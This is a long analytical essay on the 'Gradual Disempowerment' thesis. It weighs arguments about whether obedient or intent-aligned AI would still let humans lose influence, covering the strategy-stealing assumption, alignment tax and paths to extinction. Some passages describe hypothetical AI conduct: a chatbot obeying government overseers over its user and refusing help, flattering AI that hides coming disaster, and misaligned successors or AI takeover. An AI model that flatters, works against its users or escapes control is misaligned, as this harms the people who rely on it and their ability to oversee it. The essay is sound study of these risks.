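This is plausible for companies in fierce competition, but leaders are also limited by other people, such as directors, voters, generals and civil servants. AI could remove many of those limits, and a dictator who also had no serious foreign rival would be freer to follow personal wishes than any dictator has been. Kulveit's point therefore depends on competition between institutions staying strong after competition within them has weakened.

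### People who want conflicting things

Kulveit also doubts that an AI system can simply follow a person's intent, because people want things that conflict. He calls this the self-unalignment problem, the title of a 2023 essay he published with Rose Hadshar. Suppose someone wants to stop gambling but also wants to place a bet tonight. Telling an AI system to do what this person wants doesn't settle whether it should place the bet.

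One participant in the online discussion noted that AI could also influence the choice: if an action has one good consequence and one bad one, the AI can emphasise either, which may change the person's preference. Kulveit wrote that if AI systems start from a muddle of conflicting values and keep refining it, they could end up with almost any values, including very bad ones. He said that he and Christiano had disagreed about this for years. He acknowledged that current AI systems already do a good deal of this kind of interpretation, and that the results sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

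The problem is greater for institutions. A health ministry may want shorter queues, lower spending and satisfied doctors at once. No single person holds the ministry's intent, so an AI told to serve it would have to rely on budgets, targets and recent instructions, which would tend to favour whatever the ministry already measures.

Critics can reply that an AI system that leaves its user miserable was never aligned with that user, but the two sides partly mean different things by "aligned". A person may sincerely prefer not to question a belief or disturb a comfortable routine, and an AI that respects this preference is following the user's intent even if the user regrets it years later.

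### Obedience to risky orders

Krueger replied to critics in the same discussion that he didn't think alignment would solve gradual disempowerment. He imagined an intent-aligned AI system telling its operator that it could build a more powerful successor, which would let the operator beat its rivals but had only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. The operator could say yes, and the system, having been honest about the danger, would obey and build the successor.

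If an operator took this gamble seven times, and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48 per cent. An operator who feared going out of business might still accept each gamble. As a real example of similar reasoning, Duvenaud says that several leaders of AI companies became convinced that AI threatened humanity's survival and concluded that they had to join the race to have any influence over it.

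Unlike the rest of the argument, Krueger's example ends with misaligned AI. It shows that obedient AI can have disobedient successors, which is a good reason not to treat alignment as something developers achieve once. It leaves open whether people would lose influence if every successor obeyed.

### Four meanings of "aligned"

The paper's definition of alignment covers what humans want "individually or collectively". Whether the paper's claim about intent alignment holds depends a good deal on whose wants the AI system satisfies.

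| What an "aligned" AI system does | Would people still lose influence? |
|---|---|
| Follows its operator's instructions | Yes, if the other premises hold, because the operator can tell it to replace people |
| Serves one person's considered interests | Possibly, depending on who has such a system and whether people can act together |
| Serves an institution's goals | Yes, if the institution no longer needs people and competition decides its goals |
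| Serves humanity as a whole | Not if such systems prevail and judge correctly what humanity wants |

The claim is easiest to defend for AI that follows instructions, because such AI counts as aligned whatever its instructions are. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that fully aligned AI could cause a catastrophe if the people who control it have thoughtless or malicious goals, and that a small group with a near-monopoly on such AI could take control of everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends the worry to operators with ordinary goals, such as a company that wants to cut costs but is neither malicious nor especially thoughtless.

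AI that serves a person's considered interests would be much better. It would warn the gambler about the bet, and it might tell a voter that a popular policy would weaken the voter's rights in ten years. But a person can understand the world well and act on their own values while living in a society that doesn't fit those values, a distinction that *Who's in Charge?* draws explicitly. Millions of well-advised people could each see where things were heading and still be unable to change it alone. In the online discussion, the paper's leading critic argued that people wouldn't need to act together, because if individuals each used aligned AI to pursue power for themselves, some humans would be left with most of it.

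The argument applies best to AI systems that serve an institution's goals. Some institutions, such as hospitals and public schools, have explicit duties to people, and an AI system that faithfully carried out those duties might protect people better than overworked staff. The danger comes from institutions whose goals changed because they had to compete, or because they no longer needed the people who might have objected.

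The argument would mostly fail if AI systems served humanity as a whole. A system that understood and cared about what people collectively want would not help an institution push them aside, unless people really wanted that. Building such a system would be hard, because people disagree about religion, wealth and much else, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh their views. Different systems trying to serve humanity could also reach different conclusions.

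*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that laws guaranteeing people a share of resources would not remove the need for AI that cares about people. Once people had no leverage left, they could not enforce those laws themselves. Enforcement would require either another AI that cared about them or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with an evolutionary model in which AI systems copy themselves and sometimes fail. If people repair only the systems that treat them well, good behaviour can spread even when it slows copying in normal times. But the level of good behaviour that helps AI systems spread most may be too low to sustain the human population. Good behaviour also spreads this way only if people can still choose which systems to repair, and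 gradual disempowerment would take away that kind of power.

### A second problem beside the first

Kulveit and his co-authors do not deny that AI systems might disobey or turn on their makers, but they conclude that humanity's future may depend on keeping society's main institutions guided by human values as well as on preventing overtly hostile AI. Krueger added that even if alignment would solve gradual disempowerment, the problem would still matter because nobody can assume researchers will solve alignment. When Wiblin described the paper as being about human versus AI control, Duvenaud objected that it was about whether institutions stay aligned with people.

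Kulveit and his co-authors note that one of them, Krueger, had joined Andrew Critch in 2020 in urging researchers to study the side effects of many AI systems interacting. Most effort has gone elsewhere, though. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, which summarizes Duvenaud's 2025 Guardian article, describes his concern that AI companies are racing to prevent rogue takeovers while AI quietly outcompetes people throughout society. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the companies' safety commitments deal with sudden catastrophes, and that no one company can fix slower changes, such as large numbers of people forming relationships with AI. He thought companies could still help by publishing more data on how people use their systems.

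If the paper is right, a company could pass every test of whether its AI obeys instructions and still contribute to the loss of human influence. Researchers would also have to study whether a whole society of people, firms, states and AI systems serves its members, which the authors call ecosystem alignment. That work would need experts on institutions, economics and culture as much as experts on machine learning.

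Duvenaud doesn't want researchers to abandon the older problem of preventing AI systems from escaping human control, which he said was still "massively underinvested in". He said that work on aligning civilisation had even less investment and was much harder to make progress on, but that it had many potential allies because hardly anyone is against better institutions. In the future he considers most likely, people gradually lose some of their influence, and then a failure of alignment or a sudden takeover removes the rest.

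Some alignment researchers think that aligning each AI with its operator would largely solve the problem of gradual disempowerment. If reliable AI cost little more than unreliable AI, they argue, people could use it to pursue power as effectively as any rival, and at least some humans would keep control.

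## Testing the claim with reliably obedient AI

Suppose every AI system did what its operator wanted, and making it obedient cost almost nothing. Mowshowitz thinks people would still hand AI more and more power, until it controlled the future and humanity was unlikely to survive for long. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the problem would no longer be existential, although he worries that a few people would use obedient AI to seize power.

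Even if AI were reliably obedient, institutions could run most AI systems, and competition could push them to replace people. But the operators could give different orders, so much depends on whether they would notice what was happening and could change course without losing too much.

### Asking the AI for advice

Greenblatt expects powerful people to ask AI whether their plans would cause them to lose power. For example, directors who planned to let AI run their company could first ask an honest AI system how much power they would have in ten years. If it told them they would have none, they would choose another plan. He finds it hard to believe that alignment would work and powerful people would never think of asking this. The directors wouldn't have to be public-spirited or reach an agreement with their rivals, because each one who wanted to keep power would have a selfish reason to vote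 against the plan.

Krueger thinks asking would be too slow, because a company that waits for people to reflect will lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Greenblatt answers that the owners could ask once how to set the company up and then let an obedient AI system make every decision for them. He thinks who makes the decisions matters much less than who gets to spend the profits.

That is a good answer to the concern that asking for advice causes delays, since a company can keep running while its owners think. But following the advice may still be expensive. If the AI system recommends that people keep a veto over large investments and the veto slows the company down, the owners have to choose between control and growth.

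Kulveit asks who the "we" in this argument are. He imagines an ordinary user whose chatbot agrees that the country is disempowering its people and that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. The chatbot then says it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because government-aligned systems oversee it, and offers mental health advice instead. It is obeying someone other than the user. Kulveit's joke is a fair reply on behalf of the public, but it doesn't apply to ministers and large shareholders, whom Greenblatt mainly has in mind. Greenblatt accepts that institutions might deceive many people or deny them good AI advisers, but he doubts that the people who run those institutions would let the same thing happen to themselves.

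The advice could also be honest but wrong. A participant in the same online discussion suggested that companies will train AI mostly for work that makes money, and that it may remain poor at other difficult problems, such as how institutions change over decades. A developer can check within minutes whether an AI system's code runs, but would have to wait twenty years to check a twenty-year political forecast.

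Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that better advice would change much. He half-seriously proposes a law of conservation of wisdom, under which an AI system that serves unwise wants doesn't create wisdom. Hugo Chávez introduced price controls in Venezuela in 2003, and shortages followed. He could have consulted the world's best economists first, and they would have warned him against the controls. Byrnes sees no reason why an AI adviser would have done better.

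His other example is the start of the Covid pandemic, when American regulators stopped most laboratories from using their own tests without emergency approval. People didn't need superhuman advice to know that testing was useful. Byrnes thinks junior officials were asking what the standard procedure was and senior officials were asking how to avoid embarrassment, and obedient AI would have helped them with those questions.

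Developers could instead build AI that gives more weight to what its users would want after careful thought. Byrnes sees a difficulty with this, because such a system would change its users as well as serve them. People would no longer be fully in control, so the developers would have to get the system's judgement right the first time. Some users would also avoid it. Religious fundamentalists, for example, would be unlikely to choose a system known for talking people out of their faith.

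The difficulty is real, but a good doctor tells patients things they don't want to hear without taking over their lives. Greenblatt's argument requires only that people be wise enough to want to keep their own power. The advice Chávez ignored was about the welfare of Venezuelans, and he held office until his death in 2013. Leaders who neglect warnings about their people often pay close attention to warnings about themselves, so honest AI advice would probably protect the powerful better than the public.

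### Keeping one's share

Byrnes adds that some dangers can be avoided only if nearly everyone takes good advice. If half of all governments let their AI systems negotiate an end to an arms race and the other half refuse, the race continues. Greenblatt replies that people who act sensibly could keep what they have, whatever the others do. He relies on an idea that Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019.

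The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Christiano applied a looser version to competition with AI. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and a hostile AI system controls 1 per cent. People could divide into 99 equal groups, each copying whatever the hostile system does to gain influence. On average they should end up with 99 per cent of the influence gained. This works only if people have AI that is as capable as the hostile system and able to pursue their interests, because otherwise the hostile system could think of plans that nobody else could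 carry out. People would also have to collect influence that is useful for almost any purpose, such as money or computing power, so that they could decide later how to use it.

Greenblatt argues that obedient AI would meet these conditions. People own capital today, and each owner could have a cheap and very capable AI representative to invest and negotiate. Owners would then keep roughly their starting share without coordinating, as long as they saved as much as their rivals. Christiano had already considered the case where they save less. If people in his example put only a tenth of their resources into gaining influence and the hostile system puts in everything, the system's share could grow from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

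Even if the assumption holds perfectly, it protects only people who already own capital. An accountant with no savings has influence today because employers need her work and politicians want her vote. If AI does the work, she keeps her initial share of capital, which is zero. Davidson points out that votes also work differently from money. A minority with a tenth of all wealth can spend it as it likes, but a minority with a tenth of the votes may get nothing when the majority decides how to use a common resource.

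### Whether control costs something once or every year

Krueger objects that people who insist on staying in charge will fall behind. He describes two competing teams of humans and AI. Every week each team decides whether its humans should remain in charge, and the more powerful team survives. The first team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second asks for the same, provided that its humans are certain to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that the first team will survive and that its humans will have lost power.

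The second team is paying what AI researchers call an alignment tax, which is whatever an actor gives up in speed, cost or performance to keep its AI systems reliably under human direction. How much damage the tax does depends on how long it lasts. Let both teams start with equal resources, and let the first grow by 30 per cent a year and the careful one by 25 per cent. After t years the careful team's share of the total is

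1 / (1 + (1.30/1.25)^t)

For comparison, a careful team could lose half its resources at the start and then grow by 30 per cent, the same rate as its rival.

| Years | Share if the careful team grows 5 points more slowly every year | Share if it loses half its resources once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 31% | 33% |
| 50 | 12% | 33% |
| 100 | 2% | 33% |

The single loss hurts much more at first, but from about the eighteenth year the small annual cost has done more harm. A team that pays that cost for 50 years becomes about 70,000 times richer, but its share still shrinks to an eighth.

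Greenblatt objected to the winner-takes-all rule in Krueger's example and proposed a different version. Two AI companies are evenly matched, except that one has a random lead of up to three months. One company wants only its own AI systems to gain power, and the other wants its people to keep control. If aligning AI takes no time, the second company wins half the time. If alignment is unsolved and takes the company a month to work on, it wins only when its lead is longer than a month, which happens a third of the time. If the month's work succeeds in half of those cases, people keep control in one case out of six. That would be a terrible loss, but Greenblatt thinks it would happen only once, because AI systems that were trying to help would then keep their successors aligned.

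Krueger expects the cost to continue. Even if an AI system were perfectly aligned, its operator would be irresponsible to trust it without strong evidence, which he thinks will be extremely expensive to get. Operators willing to trust each new system without that evidence would get ahead. Davidson argues, in Greenblatt's favour, that millions of AI researchers working more than a hundred times faster than people could improve alignment enormously within a few years. But he admits that alignment may become harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex.

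If making AI obedient takes little effort, as assumed in this test, most of this disadvantage disappears. The rest comes from keeping humans in charge, and its size depends on what "in charge" means. If people have to understand and approve important decisions, they will slow their AI systems down every year, probably by more as the systems get faster. If they only have to be able to change the instructions and collect the profits, control causes almost no delay, and Krueger's first team gains little by giving it up. The disadvantage could also shrink over time. If the five-point gap halved every year, the careful team would still end up with about 48 per cent.

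Even if AI obeyed people perfectly, they would still have one disadvantage, because they want to consume some of what they own. Suppose a team and its rival began with equal resources and both earned 30 per cent a year. If the team spent 1 per cent of its resources annually and the rival spent nothing, the team's share would fall from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent after 50 years. But if the rival's AI systems also obeyed people, those people would presumably want to spend something too.

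Copying a rival's strategy also doesn't help when the strategy harms everybody. Greenblatt accepts that, in principle, actors pursuing power could do so much damage that they all end up with almost nothing. His example is industry growing so fast that its waste heat boils the oceans, though he expects countries to reach an agreement before then. He says neither he nor the paper has a plausible example of this kind that would leave people powerless. One of the paper's authors replied that the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. People might be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, they might continue even though they can see the danger.

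### AI as an extension of its user

In the discussion under Mowshowitz's post, a researcher objected that the right kind of AI would remove the problem. Alignment researchers call an AI system corrigible if its operators can correct it or shut it down without resistance. The researcher had a stronger meaning in mind, in which the system behaves as a part of its user and has no separate aims. He compared this kind of system to prosthetic legs and a merely correctable one to a sedan chair, because someone with prosthetic legs is still the one walking. If AI were like this, it would make people more capable instead of displacing them. He admitted that nobody has a technical plan for building such a system yet.

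Greenblatt agreed with the objection but noted that the paper's authors did not. One of them confirmed this, saying that even perfectly faithful AI representatives might fail to solve collective problems. He wasn't certain, and thought the outcome depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. If several neighbouring states were in an arms race and each acquired a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they could not withdraw. The less sophisticated side might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out later.

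Better technology can make promises easier to check, which is some reason for optimism. The arms control treaties of the 1970s, for example, relied on satellites that let each side count the other's missile silos. But smarter people also find cleverer ways around a treaty, and nobody has evidence about how the balance between checking and evasion would change if every negotiator had superhuman help.

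A simpler weakness of the objection is that corrigible AI would keep each user in control of a machine but would not make employers or governments need that user. An AI system that makes a ministry more capable may also reduce the number of officials it needs. AI helps an individual worker only if she adds something to what the system can do alone. If every firm can buy the same system, having one gives her no advantage in getting hired.

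A commenter on Christiano's work raised a different objection, that a corrigible system respects what its user wants at the moment, while a successful competitor has to plan for the long term. Christiano answered that a user can simply want long-term success now, for instance by telling the AI system to make money and keep the user in control of it. This seems right for users who know they want to keep control.

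### Everyone, or everyone except a few

Davidson doubts that obedient AI could leave all humans without power. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people, so he treats the idea as a useful way to think about those two dangers rather than as an important danger of its own. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if alignment were solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

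He asks why the few dozen people in charge of the American and Chinese governments and the main AI companies would let it happen. They could have truthful superhuman assistants and would be few enough to negotiate. At worst, they could shelter in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then come out and control whatever those systems had won. Another critic asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by complaining that people were starving while the country built gold statues to AI. This critic asks for one simple story, plausible at every step, that ends with AI pursuing values no human holds.

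Kulveit's response depends on what "aligned" means. He agrees with Davidson about AI that carries out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. But if AI only does what its developer wants and approves, he thinks people could still lose power, and not only to other people.

He also doubts that formal power remains real power, and again uses the British monarchy as an example. In the thirteenth century, the king had a large say in what his customs officials collected and could spend the money. Today's tax officials still collect in the king's name, but he controls almost none of the revenue. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to serve either the state as an institution or particular people. If they served the state, politicians would approve whatever the systems proposed. If they served particular people, a president would become a personal dictator, which Kulveit expects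 officials and citizens to resist.

Duvenaud makes a similar comparison in his interview with Wiblin, asking how kings who once owned everything became figureheads with a very small part of the surplus. A reader of Kulveit's response pointed out that English kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, James II fled in 1688, and later monarchs had good reason to accept limits. The reader thought this looked more like an AI takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others. The comparison is also limited because the power kings lost went to other people.

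With obedient AI, too, any power a figurehead lost would have to pass to someone or something else. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the danger and change the AI's goals, and why an AI system serving the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. His first question suggests testing whether any person or group can rewrite the instructions of the AI systems that run a country. A group that can do so has power, even if it understands little of the systems' daily work. Humans as a whole lose power only if nobody can rewrite those instructions.

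One of the paper's authors describes how a government might get into that position. It starts using an AI system slightly more capable than people. Officials disagree over whether the system's founding instructions should put world peace or the country first, and the instructions end up muddled. Factions then compete to edit them, until the system mainly promotes the growth of some part of the existing power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised. No AI system disobeys in this story, although the author doesn't say whether the people at the top of that structure would still be in charge. Greenblatt concedes that infighting could lead a government to give AI a goal seriously at odds with humanity's, and that this could be an existential problem.

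Defenders of the paper also suggest that leaders might give power away for personal reasons. A ruler could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and other rulers might have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Davidson thought the AI must be misaligned in this case, because otherwise the ruler could hand over to a system that shared the ruler's aims. The reply was that the ruler might not care what happened later. That may be true of some rulers, but the scenario requires nearly all of them to be this short-sighted, or the short-sighted ones to defeat the rest.

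Davidson tried to construct his own version of the scenario in which alignment is solved. Customers and governments prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering truthful AI and come to believe that the flattering kind is truthful. When disaster approaches, no AI system warns anyone. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely, because the companies' staff would want truthful AI and the systems would have to be accurate wherever users could check them.

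Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to well-aligned AI would be a loss, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to hand them over could be a grave mistake. A person who can take a task back from an obedient system hasn't lost much, but most people couldn't take decisions back from the systems that ran their employer or their government.

Assuming that AI is obedient therefore does not refute the claim that most people could lose their influence. Honest advice would not give an unemployed accountant bargaining power, and if she had no capital to begin with, the strategy-stealing assumption would not help her either. The claim still depends on how far institutions serve people because the institutions need them.

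The claim that all humans could lose their influence is much weaker. To show that this is likely, Kulveit and his co-authors would have to establish that human control is a permanent disadvantage, or that institutions will adopt instructions that nobody can later change. Their replies make both conceivable, but neither seems probable if AI is reliable and easy to direct. The difference also matters to people without power, because a small group that still controlled its AI systems could decide to share what it had, or other people could try to make it share.

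## From lost influence to extinction or a permanently limited future

Losing influence would not obviously be an existential catastrophe, since people who depend on what a powerful few choose to share might still live well. The executive summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues in one sentence that the loss "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes" because it would be global and permanent and because people need substantial resources to flourish. The rest of the paper suggests several ways this could happen, each of which requires something else to go wrong besides the loss of influence.

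### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People can recover from other disasters, so by this definition a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrifying but not existential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the definition is far too strict because it treats mass suffering that humanity survives as a lesser problem. The moral objection is reasonable, but Kulveit and his co-authors accept Bostrom's definition, so they have to show that people could never recover their influence.

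*Gradual Disempowerment* also relies on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which describes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction; an unrecoverable collapse, in which civilisation breaks down everywhere and the survivors can never rebuild it; and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays stuck in a form with little value. A small group may impose this kind of dystopia on everybody else. It can also exist without a tyrant, if people dislike their world but can't act together to change it, or like it because they don't realise how much better it could be.

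Gradual disempowerment most resembles what Bostrom calls a whimper, in which a civilisation of beings far more capable than present-day humans develops in a way that gradually and irrevocably destroys nearly everything we value. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes one of his examples, in which evolutionary pressures wear away human potential or even our core values. Bostrom added that this might take a long time, but that early choices could determine whether it happens.

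Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI, and his later paper *Existential Risk* refers to that life's potential for "desirable future development". If AI systems replaced people and had excellent lives, this might not count as an existential catastrophe under his definition. But Kulveit and his co-authors count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as one, whatever happens to the AI systems.

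### When people cannot afford land and food

The most direct way for people to die in a rich economy is for the things they need to become too expensive. Kulveit and his co-authors write that AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. They cite Korinek and Stiglitz, who considered whether AI could bring back the conditions described by the economist Thomas Malthus. He argued in 1798 that a population tends to grow until it can only just feed itself. In that case, firms would keep adding AI workers as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. More AI workers would push up the price of whatever they needed, until people could no longer afford basic necessities and might be too weak to defend their property.

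Famines have happened without a large fall in the food supply. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, happened after a harvest only slightly below the average of earlier years. Wartime spending in Calcutta drove up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages did not keep up. Other historians think the shortage was larger, but most agree that labourers starved partly because other people could pay more. Sen also observed that major famines don't happen in functioning democracies, because governments that face elections and a free press act to prevent them. So people would probably starve only if the state had also stopped answering to them.

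A person uses about 100 watts of food energy, so eight billion people use about 800 billion watts, or 0.8 terawatts (TW). The world's data centres, including those that run AI, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 0.055 TW. People therefore eat over 14 times as much energy as all data centres consume. If data centres' use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would match the energy in people's food in about ten years.

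AI systems need electricity rather than food, though, so they would compete with people mainly for land. The figures below are based on a solar farm producing a yearly average of 10 watts per square metre, a rough value for sunny places.

| Use or source of energy | Average power (TW) |
|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 0.055 |
| Food eaten by eight billion people | 0.8 |
| Solar farms on a tenth of the Sahara | 9 |
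| All human energy use today | 20 |
| Solar farms on all the world's cropland | 160 |

The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land would produce about 20 kilowatts, 200 times the energy in one person's food and enough to run roughly ten current AI chips with their cooling. An AI firm could therefore easily outbid a farmer. Solar developers in the United States already commonly offer landowners several times the rent that farmers pay.

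But AI firms would have little reason to buy most of the world's farmland for a long time. Solar farms on less than 0.04 per cent of it could power every data centre of 2025. A tenth of the Sahara could supply more than 160 times as much electricity as data centres used that year, and at 30 per cent annual growth data centres would take almost 20 years to need that much. People near data centres may face higher bills much sooner, but a worldwide shortage of farmland would come only after data centres' electricity use had doubled many times. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud similarly expects a long and fairly pleasant period before some basic resource becomes scarce, though he doesn't have a strong view on whether it would be land or power.

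### Whether feeding everyone is cheap

In the online discussion of the paper, Greenblatt argued that feeding all humans costs around 1 per cent of world output, and that this share would shrink as AI grew the economy. Another participant replied that AI could use the same land and energy for far more valuable work. He also thought food alone was too low a standard, since keeping people as comfortable as they are now takes almost everything today's economy produces.

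Greenblatt's figure is about right for a very poor diet. United Nations agencies estimated that in 2017 the cheapest diet with enough calories cost 79 cents per person a day, adjusted for local prices, and a healthy diet cost $3.75. Feeding everyone the cheapest diet would have taken nearly 2 per cent of world output, and the healthy diet nearly 9 per cent. If food prices stayed the same and output grew by 30 per cent a year, the healthy diet would cost less than 1 per cent of output after nine years.

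The participant also objected that a company supporting people would lose its investors and customers to one that didn't. That is a good argument against relying on individual companies to support people, but a weaker one against a tax on every company, although companies could still move to countries without one. Greenblatt replied that people might well lose their jobs, and that he was claiming only that the humans who kept control could cheaply support everyone else.

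The claim that food is cheap also assumes that its price won't rise much faster than incomes. Suppose a woman receives a basic income of 10,000 a year and spends 1,000 on food. If her income rises by 10 per cent a year while the price of land, and therefore of food, rises by 30 per cent, food will take her whole income after about 14 years, even though that income will have almost quadrupled. People who owned farmland would become very rich over the same period, so everyone could be priced out this way only if humans as a whole had lost their land through sale, theft or taxation.

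Duvenaud thinks the pressure could be moral as well as economic. He imagines a family living happily on an acre of land while the rest of society comes to see them as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support perhaps millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving. A government that accepted this argument could take the land even if the family refused to sell.

### An economy that stops supplying people

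People could also have money but be unable to buy what they needed. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest that as people's share of spending fell, firms might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive. Goods that take a lot of resources would first become expensive and then unavailable. Things that depend mostly on inexpensive AI thinking, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might remain plentiful.

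Fixed costs explain how this could happen even if people didn't become poorer. Suppose a medicine factory costs 100 million a year to run, however much it produces. With 50 million customers, each has to pay 2 a year to cover that cost. With only one million, each has to pay 100, and the firm might convert the factory to make something for data centres. But if people's total spending stays large, another firm would have good reason to supply them, and AI should make small factories cheaper to design and run. So this outcome is likely only if most people have already lost most of their income, or if some shortage makes it far more profitable to supply AI.

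People would also have to be unable to provide for themselves. Roughly half of the world's population eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, so eight billion people could not all return to traditional farming, even if they had the land and the skills. When Cuba lost its Soviet supplies of oil and fertiliser after 1991, Cubans lost about five kilograms on average, but the government rationed food and most people survived. A state that had no use for its citizens might not ration food.

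The failure could be sudden even if the dependence built up slowly. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Firms had taken years to automate trading. Then a single large sale of futures contracts set off selling by high-frequency trading programs, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value before recovering, all in less than half an hour. A failure in an automated food or power system could be equally abrupt, but it would be much harder to reverse. If people had lost the skills and equipment to restore these systems, the result might be the unrecoverable collapse Ord describes.

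### Harm as a by-product of industry

An industry can kill people by changing the environment they live in, even if it doesn't compete with them for anything. Andrew Critch, who wrote about the production web with Stuart Russell, calls a broader version of that scenario industrial dehumanization. In it, companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain themselves without people. Humanity then dies from pollution, resource depletion, war or a combination. In earlier writing, Critch listed farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air among the things people need and machines mostly don't.

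In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) puts the chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result at 35 per cent. He adds a 50 per cent chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization, which he says doesn't overlap with the first, for a total of 85 per cent by 2050. He thinks people will most likely cede control in this second way between 2030 and 2040, with the last of them dying between 2040 and 2050. On these figures, if humanity avoided the first danger, it would still have a 77 per cent chance of dying out from the second (50 divided by 65).

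These estimates are Critch's personal judgements, and they are far higher than most. The philosopher Émile Torres reports that Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. One reader of Critch's post wrote that it doesn't make a full case for his theory.

A rough calculation suggests that waste heat from industry would take a while to threaten everyone. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 TW today, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW from the sun. If industry released 1 per cent as much heat as the sun supplies, the planet would eventually warm by around 2°C, on top of warming from greenhouse gases. Energy use would have to grow sixtyfold to reach that level, which would take 43 years at 10 per cent annual growth and 16 years at 30 per cent. Toxic chemicals or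 the destruction of farmland could do serious harm sooner, but they would probably affect some regions long before others, so people would have some warning.

A warning helps only if somebody can act on it. In 1974 scientists proposed that chemicals used in refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Chin uses this as an example of an industry harming people outside it, but it is also an example of governments successfully correcting a harm that would have caused skin cancers among their own citizens.

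Critch expects correction to fail because a growing and increasingly powerful group of people will accept human extinction. His scenario therefore depends on some influential people approving of the outcome, which *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require. A commenter on his post replied that people who strongly oppose extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. The commenter thought the harder part would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do about it, and that AI could help with both. If Critch is right about the timing, they would have perhaps ten years or more with very capable AI to reach that agreement.

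### War and hostile states

War between automated states could kill enormous numbers of people even if none of those states wanted to harm humanity. Governments now lose workers, taxpayers and soldiers when their populations die, which gives even ruthless leaders some reason to prevent mass deaths. A state that depended on machines would mostly protect its power stations and chip factories. Greenblatt thinks it is plausible that more than half of all people will die in conflicts during the transition to very advanced AI. He doubts that this would leave all the survivors without power, or that biological weapons would kill everyone. To cause extinction, a war would probably have to make nearly the whole planet uninhabitable, or an enemy would have to hunt down the survivors.

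A state could also turn against its own people. In the most extreme version that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, it removes human decisions from government because they are slow or a security risk. The result would be a totalitarian system with citizens "struggling to maintain basic autonomy and dignity", which is closer to Ord's idea of a dystopia than to extinction. A state that saw no use for people might neglect them, but it would need another reason to kill them, such as fear that they would rebel.

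This kind of rule would be an existential catastrophe only if it covered the whole world. If a few countries still needed or respected their people, people elsewhere could escape to them and perhaps organise resistance from there. Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to push most states towards it, but states that fight or spy on each other can also weaken each other's regimes, as Germany's enemies did in 1945. So either every competing state would have to become hostile to its people, or one would have to defeat all the others and then remain stable.

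### Whether people could recover

Extinction is permanent, but people have overthrown or outlasted many oppressive governments. Kulveit and his co-authors give a good reason why this history may not be reassuring. Rulers have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but their institutions still depended on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. If AI ended that dependence, a harmful system might last indefinitely.

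The authors add that disempowerment may weaken the usual means of correcting mistakes, and that people may not even recognise the harm. People could also lose the knowledge needed to run things themselves. All of this would make recovery difficult, but the authors call the loss "irreversible", which is a much stronger claim. If people had only a 3 per cent chance of regaining control in each decade, they would have a 95 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years. For the loss to be irreversible, something would have to keep that chance close to zero for a very long time.

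Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when everyone dies from the earlier moment when people can no longer avoid it. He quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who guessed in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away, but that extinction was ten to twenty years away because robotics is difficult. Mowshowitz finds this plausible. He also thinks it possible that the point of no return had already passed, because people might have no way out left that they were willing to take.

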